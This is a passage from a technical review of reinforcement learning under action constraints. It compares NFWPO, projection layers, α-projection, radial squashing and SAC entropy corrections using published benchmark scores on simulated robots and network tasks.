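The actor's proposal (1.2, 0.6) moves towards this point, so both commands fall. The stall also disappears, because at the executed action (0.5, 0.5), the furthest feasible action is (−2, −2) and the reference action is (0.375, 0.375), which is well inside the set.

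A drawback is that the size of the step depends on the size of the feasible set and hardly on the slope. At (0.31, 0.31), close to the optimum, the slope is only (−0.02, −0.02), but the reference action is still about (0.19, 0.19), far past the optimum. A small $\alpha$ and slow actor updates limit such overshoots. Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for most tasks and 0.01 for HalfCheetah.

Their convergence proof covers a simpler version of the algorithm with a finite number of states, a separate table entry for each state's action and an exact Q-function. Rewards and transition probabilities must vary smoothly with the action. In this version, $\alpha$ is proportional to the Frank-Wolfe gap

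$$G(s) = g^\top(c - a)$$

which is zero only if no feasible direction improves the action to first order. For the two motors, the gap at (0.5, 0.5) is 2, although the gradient through the projection is zero there. Lin and colleagues prove that the policy never gets worse in any state from one iteration to the next. They also prove that the smallest overall gap in the first $T$ iterations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm thus approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy.

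The guarantee does not extend to NFWPO, which has a neural actor, a learned critic and a constant $\alpha$. Lin and colleagues also state that NFWPO is equivalent to DDPG without constraints. Their proof treats an ordinary gradient step as the unconstrained form of the Frank-Wolfe step. Strictly speaking, the second step of the algorithm has no solution in that case, because a linear function has no maximum on an unbounded set.

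They compared NFWPO with three versions of DDPG: one with the mixed placement, one with the mixed placement and a reward penalty on the correction, and one with a projection layer that the gradient flows through. The table shows returns at the end of training, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | NFWPO | Mixed placement | Mixed placement with reward penalty | Projection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
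| Bike sharing, 5 stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Traffic in a data network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| HalfCheetah with a power cap | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

NFWPO scored highest on every task. On HalfCheetah, power (the sum of torque times angular velocity over six joints) was capped at 20, and SAC with projection came second with 4,874. NFWPO's raw actions exceeded the cap on only 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for SAC, TRPO and PPO. NFWPO's actor learns to output feasible actions because every reference action is feasible.

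The bike-sharing task gives the most direct evidence for the zero-gradient problem. Lin and colleagues measured the gradient on both sides of the projection layer during training. The gradient with respect to the executed action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the raw action was close to zero most of the time, and the policy learned almost nothing. The shape of the feasible set may explain why so little of the gradient passed through the projection. The five stations had room for 35 bikes each and had to hold exactly 150 in total, which left only 25 free places. The feasible set is therefore small and has five corners, each with four full stations and 10 bikes at the fifth. Many distant raw actions project to a corner, where the gradient with respect to the raw action is exactly zero.

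The scores are weaker evidence of how much the problem hurts performance. The projection layer was so slow that Lin and colleagues updated its actor only once every 50 steps. They used this schedule for all methods on the data network, but only for the projection layer on the other tasks. Part of the gap between 1,399 and 6,513 on HalfCheetah may therefore come from less frequent updates.

None of the DDPG baselines trained its critic on raw actions, so the comparison does not test applying the constraint inside the environment. Kasaura and colleagues tested that placement two years later and found that it performed comparably to specialised algorithms such as NFWPO.

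## 2023: A benchmark favours training the critic on raw actions

The benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues compares thirteen algorithms and covers all three placements. They included placing the constraint in the environment only as a simple baseline, and they were surprised by how well it performed.

### Four robots and twelve limits

All the experiments ran in simulation. The robots were Reacher (the two-jointed arm), Hopper (three joints), HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a two-legged walker (six joints each). An action is a vector of joint torques between −1 and 1. Kasaura and colleagues added twelve further constraints to this range, most of which cap mechanical power in one of two ways:

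$$\sum_i \lvert w_i a_i\rvert \le p \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i \max\{w_i a_i,\,0\} \le p$$

Here $w_i$ is the angular velocity of joint $i$. The left formula counts both driving power and the power a motor absorbs when it brakes a joint, while the right one counts only driving power. Each limit is equivalent to a set of linear inequalities. For six joints, the left one requires 64, one for each combination of signs.

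The remaining constraints are as follows:

- Reacher has a circular limit, $a_1^2+a_2^2\le 0.05$, and an elliptical one, which simplifies to $2(1+\cos\theta_2)\,a_1(a_1+a_2)+a_2^2\le 0.05$ and whose shape depends on the elbow angle $\theta_2$.
- HalfCheetah has a single linear inequality that involves only two of its six torques.
- Hopper and Walker2d each have a condition with two limits, a power cap of 10 and $\sum_i a_i^2\sin^2\theta_i\le 0.1$. The second limit on a joint's torque tightens as its angle approaches 90 degrees.

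Eleven of the benchmark's twelve constraints depend on the robot's state, and four of its thirteen algorithms use SAC's stochastic policy, although Markgraf and colleagues describe the benchmark as focused on deterministic policies with static constraints.

Kasaura and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten random seeds per condition, for 300,000 steps on Reacher and a million on the other robots. They took their settings from a public collection that others had tuned for TD3 and SAC on these robots, and report tuning only NFWPO's step size themselves.

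### Scores from the best checkpoint

Every 5,000 steps, Kasaura and colleagues tested the current policy on five episodes. After training, they took the policy with the best average, tested it on 50 new episodes and reported that result. Each reported score therefore comes from a policy chosen from about 60 on Reacher and about 200 on the other robots.

The new episodes remove the luck of a five-episode test, but the selection still favours unstable training. If one algorithm settles at 6,000 and another keeps swinging between 2,000 and 8,000, the second gets the higher score. An engineer who can store and test policies may accept that, but a robot that always uses its current policy would often score well below 8,000 with the second algorithm. Testing 200 policies on a real machine would also take 1,000 extra episodes, which the step counts leave out.

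Learning curves would partly reveal such swings. Kasaura and colleagues plot these curves for two conditions, the circular limit on Reacher and the power cap on HalfCheetah, but average them over the ten seeds, which smooths out swings in single runs.

### The labels translated

The benchmark's labels show the base algorithm (D for the TD3 family, S for SAC) and how it handles the constraint. A plus sign means the algorithm also penalizes infeasible raw actions.

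| Label | Placement |
|---|---|
| DPro, DPro+ | Mixed |
| DPre, DPre+, SPre, SPre+ | Constraint in the environment |
| DOpt, DOpt+ | Constraint in the policy, as a projection layer |
| DAlpha, DRad, SAlpha, SRad | Constraint in the policy, with α-projection or radial squashing, two other maps into the feasible set |
| NFW | NFWPO with TD3's improvements: the critic trains on executed actions and the actor imitates a better feasible action |

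SAC has no version with a projection layer, because its loss needs a probability density, and projected actions don't have one on the boundary. SAC also has no mixed version, so all three placements can be compared only within the TD3 family.

The table below shows the average scores for ten of the twelve constraints. "Env." means the constraint is in the environment, and "pen." means the algorithm has a penalty. The table omits Reacher with power caps of 1 and 3, where the three versions of TD3 without a penalty differed by at most about one point.

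| Robot and limit | TD3 mixed | TD3 mixed, pen. | TD3 env. | TD3 env., pen. | NFWPO | SAC env. | SAC env., pen. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, circle | −4.65 | 9.90 | 17.81 | 19.70 | 19.70 | 18.84 | 19.45 |
| Reacher, ellipse | 0.35 | 18.51 | 15.95 | 18.53 | 17.97 | 18.19 | 18.49 |
| Reacher, power 0.3 | 17.32 | 18.74 | 18.17 | 18.19 | 18.86 | 18.78 | 15.82 |
| Reacher, driving power 1 | 17.90 | 17.70 | 17.58 | 17.82 | 18.53 | 18.29 | 18.57 |
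| HalfCheetah, power 20 | 6062 | 6759 | 8255 | 8475 | 6213 | 9448 | 9973 |
| HalfCheetah, two torques | 9668 | 9853 | 9780 | 10003 | 7166 | 10079 | 10318 |
| Hopper, driving power 10 | 3151 | 3258 | 3354 | 3295 | 3309 | 3253 | 3278 |
| Hopper, two limits | 987 | 2245 | 3179 | 3261 | 1785 | 3257 | 2992 |
| Walker2d, driving power 10 | 1479 | 4694 | 4460 | 4898 | 4454 | 4446 | 4595 |
| Walker2d, two limits | 856 | 931 | 3959 | 4102 | 3408 | 3828 | 4127 |

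Standard errors are around 0.3 for most Reacher scores and about 200 to 500 on HalfCheetah, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with the constraint in the environment as a first choice, with or without the penalty, because both versions rank in the top three under most conditions. The scores support this for the version with the penalty, which is in the top three of the thirteen algorithms on nine of the twelve constraints. The version without the penalty is in the top three on only four. Some of SAC's lead is unrelated to constraints. On Reacher without any added limit, SAC scored 18.61 and TD3 scored 17.57. The two algorithms also use different batch sizes and learning rates.

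### Where the mixed placement fails

On Reacher with the circular limit, TD3 scored 17.81 with the constraint in the environment and −4.65 in the mixed placement. The limit itself does not make the task hard, since TD3 scored about the same without it.

The circle covers 4% of the square of torques that the actor can propose, and it is the same in every state. In the mixed placement, the critic therefore has no data from the other 96%, but the actor's update still uses the critic's slope there. The same fault could explain the collapse on Walker2d, where the mixed placement scored 856 under two limits and TD3 with the constraint in the environment scored 3959.

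Kasaura and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and they did not inspect the critic's values outside the feasible set. But the explanation fits the cases where the mixed placement did well, because the critic then had data for much more of the action range.

One example is HalfCheetah's limit on two torques, a single linear inequality that allows zero torque and therefore leaves at least half of the action range feasible. Under this limit, the mixed placement scored 9668, close to the 9780 scored with the constraint in the environment. Under the power cap, which covers all six joints, the mixed placement scored over 2,000 points less than the environment placement.

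Power caps also allow larger torques when the robot slows down, and a joint at rest can apply any torque because it uses no power. The critic therefore gets data on large torques from slow states and can generalise to faster ones. On Reacher with a power cap of 1, the mixed placement scored 17.44, slightly more than the 17.32 scored with the constraint in the environment.

Hopper and Walker2d have the same cap of 10 on total driving power, but the limit is tighter on Walker2d because six joints share it rather than three. The mixed placement scored 6% less than the environment placement on Hopper and 67% less on Walker2d. A programmer who tests the mixed placement only under a loose limit may therefore miss the problem.

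### When a penalty helps

For linear limits $Au\le b$ and for elliptical ones, the penalties on the raw action $u$ are

$$\big\lVert \max\{Au-b,\ 0\}\big\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\Big\{\sqrt{(u-c)^\top Q\,(u-c)}-\sqrt b,\ 0\Big\}$$

where $c$ is the centre of the ellipse and $Q$ sets its shape. Each row of $A$ has length 1, so if the raw action violates a single linear limit, the penalty is its distance from the boundary. For Reacher's circle, the penalty is the distance to the edge. For example, the raw action (1, 0) lies 0.78 outside. If a condition has both kinds of limit, the algorithm adds the two penalties together.

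On Walker2d with the driving-power cap, the penalty raised the mixed placement's score from 1479 to 4694, which is higher than TD3 scored with the constraint in the environment and no penalty. On Reacher with the elliptical limit, it raised the score from 0.35 to 18.51. These gains also fit the missing-data explanation, because a penalty keeps the raw actions near the feasible set, where the critic has data.

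The penalty did not reliably fix the problem, however. On Walker2d with two limits, it raised the score only from 856 to 931. On Reacher with the circular limit, the average reached 9.90 with a standard error of 2.69, so some runs probably learned the task while others failed. The data do not bound the critic's slope outside the feasible set, so a false slope can be too steep for the penalty to overcome.

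With the constraint in the environment, the penalty improved TD3's average on ten of the twelve constraints, but most of these gains could be due to chance. The clearest gains are on Reacher with the circular limit, from 17.81 to 19.70, and on Walker2d with the driving-power cap, from 4460 to 4898.

SAC's average improved on nine constraints, including HalfCheetah's power cap, where it rose from 9448 to 9973. On Reacher with a power cap of 0.3, however, it dropped from 18.78 to 15.82. The standard errors are below 0.5, so the drop cannot come from one or two bad runs. Kasaura and colleagues do not explain it, and TD3 shows no similar drop under the same cap.

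SAC's average also fell on Hopper with two limits, from 3257 to 2992, but this drop could be due to chance. The 2992 average has a standard error of 300, and nine runs at about 3290 plus one failed run at about 290 would produce both figures.

### Reward or actor's loss?

Kasaura and colleagues write that they "added" the penalty, but do not say whether they subtracted it from the reward or added it to the actor's loss. As precedents they cite both OptLayer, which subtracts the violation from the reward, and PROF, which adds its penalty to the actor's loss. Later descriptions do not settle the question. Markgraf and colleagues list the benchmark among works that use reward penalties, while Hung and colleagues write that the penalty guides the policy updates, which could describe either method.

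When the constraint is applied in the environment, a penalty in either the reward or the actor's loss can give the actor a gradient towards the feasible set. The critic takes the raw action as input, so it can learn that the reward penalty is larger for actions farther from the feasible set. Unlike a penalty in the actor's loss, the reward penalty also trains the actor to avoid states where further corrections are likely.

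In the mixed placement, the difference is larger. On Reacher with the circular limit, the raw actions (1, 0) and (0.3, 0) both become (0.22, 0), with penalties of 0.78 and 0.08. The critic receives only the executed action, so it gets the same input for both and learns an average of their penalties. A term in the actor's loss would push each raw action inwards directly.

The recovery on Walker2d is therefore easier to explain if the penalty was in the actor's loss, but it does not prove that the penalty was there. Lin and colleagues used a reward penalty with the mixed placement, and it helped greatly on their data-network task. A reward penalty makes actions at the boundary of the feasible set look worse than those in the interior, and the critic may extend that slope beyond the boundary.

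### Projection layers and small batches

The software for the projection layer could not handle four of the twelve constraints. On three others, with HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, it was too slow to train with the normal batch size. All three placements can therefore be compared at that batch size only on Reacher.

There, the projection layer without a penalty scored 19.12 under the circular limit, clearly more than the 17.81 with the constraint in the environment. With the penalty, the projection layer scored 19.15, less than the 19.70 with the constraint in the environment. Under the power caps, neither placement was consistently better.

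For the three constraints that were too slow, Kasaura and colleagues trained all thirteen algorithms again with a batch size of 16. These are the results for the same placements as before and the projection layer:

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, power 20 | Hopper, driving power 10 | Walker2d, driving power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 mixed | 4108 | 3166 | 2138 |
| TD3 mixed, penalty | 5303 | 3260 | 3021 |
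| TD3 environment | 5826 | 3193 | 3409 |
| TD3 environment, penalty | 6787 | 3247 | 3767 |
| TD3 projection layer | 7053 | 3154 | 2837 |
| TD3 projection layer, penalty | 7306 | 3290 | 3292 |
| NFWPO | 5984 | 3041 | 3644 |
| SAC environment | 8059 | 3303 | 3483 |
| SAC environment, penalty | 7071 | 3211 | 3600 |

On HalfCheetah, the projection layer beat TD3 with the constraint in the environment by about 1,200 points, well beyond the standard errors of 239 and 366. When both used a penalty, the layer's average was also higher, but only by about 500 points, which could be chance. On Walker2d, the order was reversed, with standard errors of more than 400 for the layer.

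These runs contradict the idea that critics trained on raw actions are always better, but they don't show what would happen at normal batch sizes. With the larger batch, TD3 with the constraint in the environment scored 8255 on HalfCheetah, over 2,400 points more than with 16 transitions. It is unclear how much the projection layer would have gained. A critic that has to learn the projection's effect from data may depend more on large batches than one that doesn't, but the benchmark didn't test this.

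### NFWPO against stronger baselines

Lin and colleagues had tested NFWPO on HalfCheetah under the same power cap. It scored 6,513, and their mixed-placement baseline scored 2,747. In the benchmark, NFWPO scored 6,213 and the mixed placement scored 6,062. NFWPO's score changed little, but its lead nearly disappeared because the baseline improved so much.

Kasaura and colleagues used TD3 rather than Lin and colleagues' DDPG, and they scored each run at its best checkpoint, whereas the older scores come from the end of training. Either change could have raised the mixed placement's score. If its runs reached good policies and then got worse, the choice of checkpoint alone would raise its score considerably.

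On Reacher, NFWPO had the best score in the TD3 family under every power cap and tied for the best under the circular limit. But it also outscored TD3 with no added limit (18.47 against 17.57), so much of its advantage on this robot may come from its different way of updating the actor rather than from better handling of the constraint. On HalfCheetah with the limit on two torques, the easiest limit for the mixed placement, NFWPO scored lowest of all the algorithms tested.

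### Running time

Kasaura and colleagues timed the first 1,000 gradient steps on HalfCheetah with batch sizes of 1, 16 and 100, and averaged the times over ten trials. Using the projection layer took much longer than applying the constraint in the environment. NFWPO's running time also grew considerably with the batch size.

The number of optimisation problems each method solves explains the pattern. With a batch of 100 and one critic update per step, a million training steps require about 150 million projections with a projection layer, compared with one million when the constraint is in the environment. NFWPO avoids computing the projection's derivatives but has to find the furthest feasible action for every state in the actor's batch.

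With TD3, the other maps into the feasible set were much faster than the projection layer. With SAC, they still had an overhead of 140–150% compared with applying the constraint in the environment and adding a penalty.

### How often the raw actions are feasible

The benchmark reports returns but not how much the projection corrects the policy's actions. Using the benchmark's code and settings, Hung and colleagues (2025) drew 100 actions from the policy at each step of a test episode and counted how many were feasible before projection. The values are averages over five seeds. Both TD3 and SAC used the penalty and had the constraint in the environment.

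| Task | TD3 | SAC | NFWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 25% | 93% | 97% |
| Hopper | 97% | 40% | 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 35% | 78% | 97% |
| Data network | 0% | 4% | 92% |

An agent can thus earn a high return even if most of the actions it proposes are infeasible, and even with a penalty. On HalfCheetah, about two thirds of TD3's proposed actions would violate the power cap if the projection were removed after training. NFWPO proposes feasible actions far more consistently, but it earned a lower return on HalfCheetah in the benchmark.

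Keeping the projection takes little time at this scale. A million test steps on HalfCheetah took 212 seconds with TD3, 254 with SAC and 180 with NFWPO, or about 0.18 to 0.25 milliseconds per step.

The benchmark's ranking may not extend beyond robots. Hung and colleagues found that TD3 and SAC with the constraint in the environment performed poorly on bike sharing and on a data network task, where packets must be distributed over communication links with limited capacity. Projection leaves feasible actions unchanged, so the actor can always execute the best action by proposing it. The poor performance must therefore come from the learning, since the actor proposes almost no feasible actions and the critic has hardly any data from inside the feasible set. Hung and colleagues instead argue that projection cannot directly find the best solutions to such problems.

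## 2020 to 2023: Smooth maps into the feasible set and SAC's entropy term

Projection can stall the actor's learning because it maps many raw actions to the same executed action. Lin and colleagues kept the projection and changed the actor's update. Other researchers replaced the projection with a different map into the feasible set, without changing the update.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the map need not choose the closest feasible action. If the best action in some state is (0.1, 0.9), it does not matter which raw action maps to it, because training adjusts the actor's proposals until the executed action is right. They instead require that the map can reach every feasible action, is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, and does not have a zero or very large derivative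 at many points.

### α-projection

Their own map, α-projection, starts from a point $c$ in the interior of the feasible set. It follows the straight line from $c$ towards the raw action $u$ and stops at $u$ or at the boundary, whichever comes first:

$$a = c + \beta\,(u-c), \qquad \beta = \min\left\{1,\ \min_{i:\ g_i^\top(u-c)>0}\ \frac{h_i - g_i^\top c}{g_i^\top (u-c)}\right\}$$

(The original name for the fraction is α, but here α is SAC's temperature.) The formula holds for linear limits $g_i^\top a \le h_i$. The numerator is the room left under limit $i$ at the centre, and the denominator is the amount the raw action would use up. The map therefore needs one division per limit and no solver.

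In the earlier two-motor examples, $a_1+a_2\le1$ and each command is between −2 and 2. If $c$ is (0, 0), the raw action (1.2, 0.6), which sums to 1.8, is scaled by $\beta=1/1.8$, and the motors execute (0.67, 0.33). Projection would give (0.8, 0.2).

If $c$ were on an edge of the feasible set, every raw action beyond that edge would map to $c$. Shah and colleagues therefore use the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set. A linear program can find this centre. Their feasible set never changes, so they compute the centre once. A robot's feasible set changes with its state, so Kasaura and colleagues store the centres in the replay buffer and reuse them in training. They also note that the set need not be convex, as long as the straight line from $c$ to each feasible action stays inside the set.

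Shah and colleagues applied the map to airport security, where a controller assigns each arriving passenger to a screening team to shorten waiting times under a hard cap on the risk of missing an attacker. At the same risk, an earlier planning method caused delays about 25% longer on average. But that method fixes its plan for a whole time window, while their controller adapts to each passenger. They also did not test a projection layer, so the gain is weak evidence of the map's own effect.

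When one limit with normal $n$ is active, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = \beta\left(I - \frac{(u-c)\,n^\top}{n^\top(u-c)}\right)$$

Multiplying this matrix by $u-c$ gives zero, because moving the raw action further from the centre along the same line does not change the executed action. Projection discards changes to the raw action perpendicular to the boundary, while α-projection discards changes along the line to the centre.

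The difference matters most near corners. Projection sends the raw action (3, −0.5) to the corner (2, −1), where no gradient gets through. α-projection executes (1.2, −0.2), where only the limit on the sum is active and the gradient is blocked in one direction. Kasaura and colleagues argue that α-projection's gradient does not vanish, because different lines end at different boundary points.

But losing one direction is enough to stall learning. Suppose the best action is again (0.3, 0.3), and the actor proposes (1.2, 0.6). The updates rotate the raw action around the centre until both commands are equal and the motors execute (0.5, 0.5). The critic's gradient there points straight at the centre, which is the lost direction, so none of it reaches the actor. With a single motor, α-projection is the same as clipping.

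### Radial squashing

Kasaura and colleagues proposed a second map, radial squashing, whose derivative is never exactly zero in any direction. Let $b$ be the point where the line from $c$ through $u$ meets the boundary. Then

$$a = c + \tanh(L)\,(b-c), \qquad L = \frac{\lVert u-c\rVert}{\lVert b-c\rVert}$$

$L$ is the raw action's distance from the centre divided by the distance from the centre to the boundary in the same direction. The raw action (1.2, 0.6) has $L=1.8$, so the executed action is (0.63, 0.32), which is 95% of the way from the centre to the boundary.

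The map sends each raw action to a different executed action, so there is no action aliasing. But it changes proposals that are already feasible, so it isn't a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense. For example, the actor has to propose about (0.35, 0.35) for the motors to execute (0.3, 0.3). The executed action can approach the boundary but never reach it.

The table shows how much of a small change in the raw action carries over to the executed action when one linear limit applies. "Along" means along the line to the centre, and "sideways" means parallel to the boundary.

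| $L$ | α-projection, along | α-projection, sideways | Radial squashing, along | Radial squashing, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |

Sideways, the two maps are nearly the same outside the feasible set. Along the line, radial squashing has the slope of the hyperbolic tangent, $1-\tanh^2 L$, which shrinks exponentially. At $L=1.8$ it still passes on a tenth of the critic's slope, which is enough to end the stall in the example. At $L=5$ almost nothing gets through. A small feasible set makes large values of $L$ common. Reacher's circular torque limit has a radius of 0.22, so the raw action (1, 0) already has $L=4.5$. (Liao and colleagues squash each joint separately with a function whose slope shrinks more slowly.)

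A small slope in the hyperbolic tangent does not necessarily hurt the final policy. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained SAC on a simulated cart that had to come to rest at a target as fast as possible, which requires full thrust in one direction and then in the other. The slope is only 0.19 at 90% thrust and 0.02 at 99%, but ordinary SAC needed just 31.6 steps on average, compared with 30.3 for the best controller.

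Shamass then added a term to the actor's loss that passed on the critic's full slope. The cart used at least 90% thrust on 99% of steps but reached the target from only 2% of starting positions. A small positive factor slows the actor's learning without changing where the critic's slope is zero, whereas the extra term changes the objective. The main test used only one actuator and an easy task, so saturation could still be a problem for a robot whose early proposals are far from the centre.

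### The density that SAC needs

TD3 can use either map as its last layer without further changes. SAC also needs the logarithm of the executed action's probability density, and the map changes that density.

In the familiar case, a single motor executes $a=\tanh(z)$, where $z$ has the normal density $p(z)$. The draws from a short interval $dz$ end up in an interval of length $da=(1-\tanh^2 z)\,dz$. Both intervals contain the same probability, so

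$$\pi(a)\,da = p(z)\,dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a) = \frac{p(z)}{1-\tanh^2 z}$$

At $a=0.9$, the map shrinks the interval to 19% of its length, which makes the density about five times as high. With several motors the factors multiply, which gives the correction that Haarnoja and colleagues use:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = \log p(z\mid s) - \sum_i \log\big(1-\tanh^2 z_i\big)$$

As *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) notes, the change-of-variables formula works for any invertible map. The general version subtracts $\log\lvert\det(\partial a/\partial u)\rvert$, where the determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small volume. For radial squashing with $m$ motors, it is

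$$\det\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = \big(1-\tanh^2 L\big)\left(\frac{\tanh L}{L}\right)^{m-1}$$

The first factor is the slope along the line, and the second is the sideways slope for the remaining $m-1$ directions. With one motor, the formula reduces to the usual correction. (In the benchmark, $u$ is the normal sample itself here, because these maps already enforce the range limits.)

The correction belongs in the actor's loss, the critic's target and the rule that tunes the temperature. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a version that includes it in all three, which measures the entropy of executed actions, with one that omits it from all three, which measures the entropy of raw actions.

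### Probability on the boundary

The formula fails for projection because the projected actions have no ordinary density on the boundary. If the knee policy's mean torque equals the cap of 0.6, projection maps half of all draws to exactly 0.6. No ordinary density can give a single point a probability of one half, so SAC would have no finite log-density for the torque that it executes most often. Gros and colleagues use the raw sample's density in ordinary policy gradients, but that density does not give the entropy of the executed actions.

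α-projection also puts probability on the boundary. With two or more motors, however, each line has its own end point, so the probability is spread over the boundary and no single point gets a finite share. Kasaura and colleagues therefore use two densities, the ordinary one for the interior and another, $q$, per unit of boundary length or area. At a boundary point $b$, $q$ collects all the raw actions on the line beyond it:

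$$q(b) = \frac{\cos\vartheta}{r_0^{\,m-1}}\int_{r_0}^{\infty} p(c+r e)\,r^{m-1}\,dr$$

Here $r_0$ is the distance from $c$ to $b$, $e$ is the direction of the line and $\vartheta$ is its angle to the boundary's normal. The integral has a closed form for a normal distribution. (Kasaura and colleagues print the factor as $1/r_0$, which is correct only for two motors.)

They define the policy's entropy as the sum of an interior term and a boundary term and set the relative weight of the two to 1, but note that this weight is arbitrary and depends on the units. For two motors, expressing torques as percentages instead of fractions adds 9.2 to the negative log-density of every interior action but only 4.6 to that of a boundary action, so SAC would favour interior actions more, although the robot is the same.

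Projection does not allow this split, because it maps whole regions of raw actions to a single corner. Sampling from a truncated distribution avoids the issue because every sampled action is feasible.

### When SAC rewards raw variety

If the environment applies the constraint, SAC can keep its existing action density because it computes the entropy of the raw actions. But the entropy bonus then rewards variety among raw actions even if the motors execute the same action every time.

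Haarnoja and colleagues set the entropy target to minus the number of actuators, which gives −1 for the knee. A uniform spread of raw torques over a width of 0.37 meets that target, whether the torques lie between 0.2 and 0.57 or between 0.6 and 0.97. The motor receives many different torques in the first case but always receives 0.6 in the second.

If the cap is the best torque, the first policy earns the full entropy bonus without losing any reward to noise. This gives SAC a reason to move its proposals beyond the limit, where it no longer explores. Krasowski and colleagues' drone results fit this account. With projection and no penalty, the safeguard corrected SAC's actions twice as often as TD3's. With random safe replacements, which do not lead to one fixed action, it corrected them less than half as often. Other differences between the two algorithms may have contributed.

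He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, tested the choice of entropy directly, though with PPO. The two entropies are related by

$$\mathcal H(a) = \mathcal H(u) + \mathbb E\big[\log\lvert\det(\partial a/\partial u)\rvert\big]$$

For normally distributed raw actions, $\mathcal H(u)$ depends only on the spread, so rewarding it widens the distribution without moving the mean. Under a hyperbolic tangent, the extra term in $\mathcal H(a)$ also pulls the mean towards the centre of the range.

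He and colleagues trained a simulated walker with 80 muscles under three entropy settings, with three seeds per setting. An action counts as near a limit if it is within 5% of that limit.

| Entropy bonus | Actions near a limit | Return | Return with the noise switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw actions | 71% | 13,829 | 899 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| Executed actions | 19% | 15,539 | 5,001 |

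Rewarding the entropy of the raw action produced a policy that performed poorly when its noise was removed. Rewarding the entropy of the executed action kept actions away from the limits, but using no entropy bonus gave the highest return. On a simulated dog with 38 actuators, the shares of actions near a limit were 46%, 24% and 5%. In SAC, the entropy bonus also enters the critic's targets, so the size of the effect may differ.

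### How the maps performed

The table shows Kasaura and colleagues' scores for both maps, alongside those with the constraint in the environment and no penalty.

| Robot and limit | TD3 env. | TD3 α-projection | TD3 radial | SAC env. | SAC α-projection | SAC radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, no added limit | 17.57 | 17.40 | 17.34 | 18.61 | 15.01 | 18.47 |
| Reacher, circle | 17.81 | 18.46 | 18.76 | 18.84 | 18.97 | 15.69 |
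| Reacher, ellipse | 15.95 | 18.34 | 17.79 | 18.19 | 14.94 | −2.26 |
| Reacher, power 0.3 | 18.17 | 18.20 | 17.88 | 18.78 | 18.58 | 19.11 |
| Reacher, power 1 | 17.32 | 17.52 | 17.98 | 18.30 | 18.29 | 18.82 |
| Reacher, power 3 | 17.32 | 17.07 | 16.40 | 18.51 | 16.90 | 17.51 |
| Reacher, driving power 1 | 17.58 | 17.89 | 17.48 | 18.29 | 16.18 | 18.80 |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 | 8255 | 9165 | 8736 | 9448 | 9646 | 7904 |
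| HalfCheetah, two torques | 9780 | 9898 | 9515 | 10079 | 10235 | 8369 |
| Hopper, driving power 10 | 3354 | 3265 | 3305 | 3253 | 3180 | 3190 |
| Hopper, two limits | 3179 | 3260 | 3251 | 3257 | 2867 | 3300 |
| Walker2d, driving power 10 | 4460 | 4071 | 4341 | 4446 | 4268 | 4319 |
| Walker2d, two limits | 3959 | 3377 | 3467 | 3828 | 4105 | 3961 |

With TD3, neither map has a consistent advantage over the environment placement. Both scored clearly lower on Walker2d with two limits, and their higher averages on HalfCheetah with the power cap could be due to chance. Comparing the maps with the projection layer is a fairer test of Shah and colleagues' argument, but Kasaura and colleagues ran that comparison on these larger robots only with a batch size of 16. In those runs, radial squashing scored 4013 on Walker2d and the projection layer scored 2837. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, both maps scored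 about the same as the layer. Giving up the closest feasible action therefore doesn't seem to lower scores.

The results vary much more with SAC. Radial squashing had the best score of all thirteen algorithms on four of the twelve constraints, but its −2.26 on Reacher's ellipse is the second-lowest Reacher score, after the mixed placement's −4.65 on the circle. α-projection was unreliable on Reacher even without an added limit. Its standard error there was 2.00, so some runs probably failed.

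Kasaura and colleagues do not explain radial squashing's two failures on Reacher. The map alone can't be the cause, since TD3 did well with it under both limits. One possible cause is SAC's entropy target, which is −2 by default for two motors. The circle has an area of 0.157, so the highest possible entropy, reached by uniformly random torques, is $\log 0.157=-1.85$. To meet the target, the policy must spread its torques over the equivalent of 86% of the circle, which leaves little room to choose good ones.

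The ellipse may be worse. With the elbow at 90 degrees, it has the same area but is 2.6 times as long as it is wide, and it is tilted relative to the two torque axes. SAC's noise is independent for each motor, so it cannot fill this shape evenly, and the entropy target may be out of reach. If so, SAC would keep raising the temperature until the entropy bonus outweighed the reward.

This would also explain why SAC did not have this problem when the constraint was in the environment, since its raw actions can then spread over the whole square of torques. But Kasaura and colleagues do not list their entropy target. The explanation also doesn't account for the result on HalfCheetah with the limit on two torques, where radial squashing trailed by 1,700 points although at least half of the action range is feasible.

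*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) addresses elongated feasible sets. Its map is also radial but proportional, so a raw action halfway to the edge of its range lands halfway to the edge of the feasible set. The map is invertible and can reach the boundary, but in a long, thin set it concentrates evenly spread raw actions in the narrow part. The method therefore first stretches and rotates the directions to match an ellipsoid that approximates the set.

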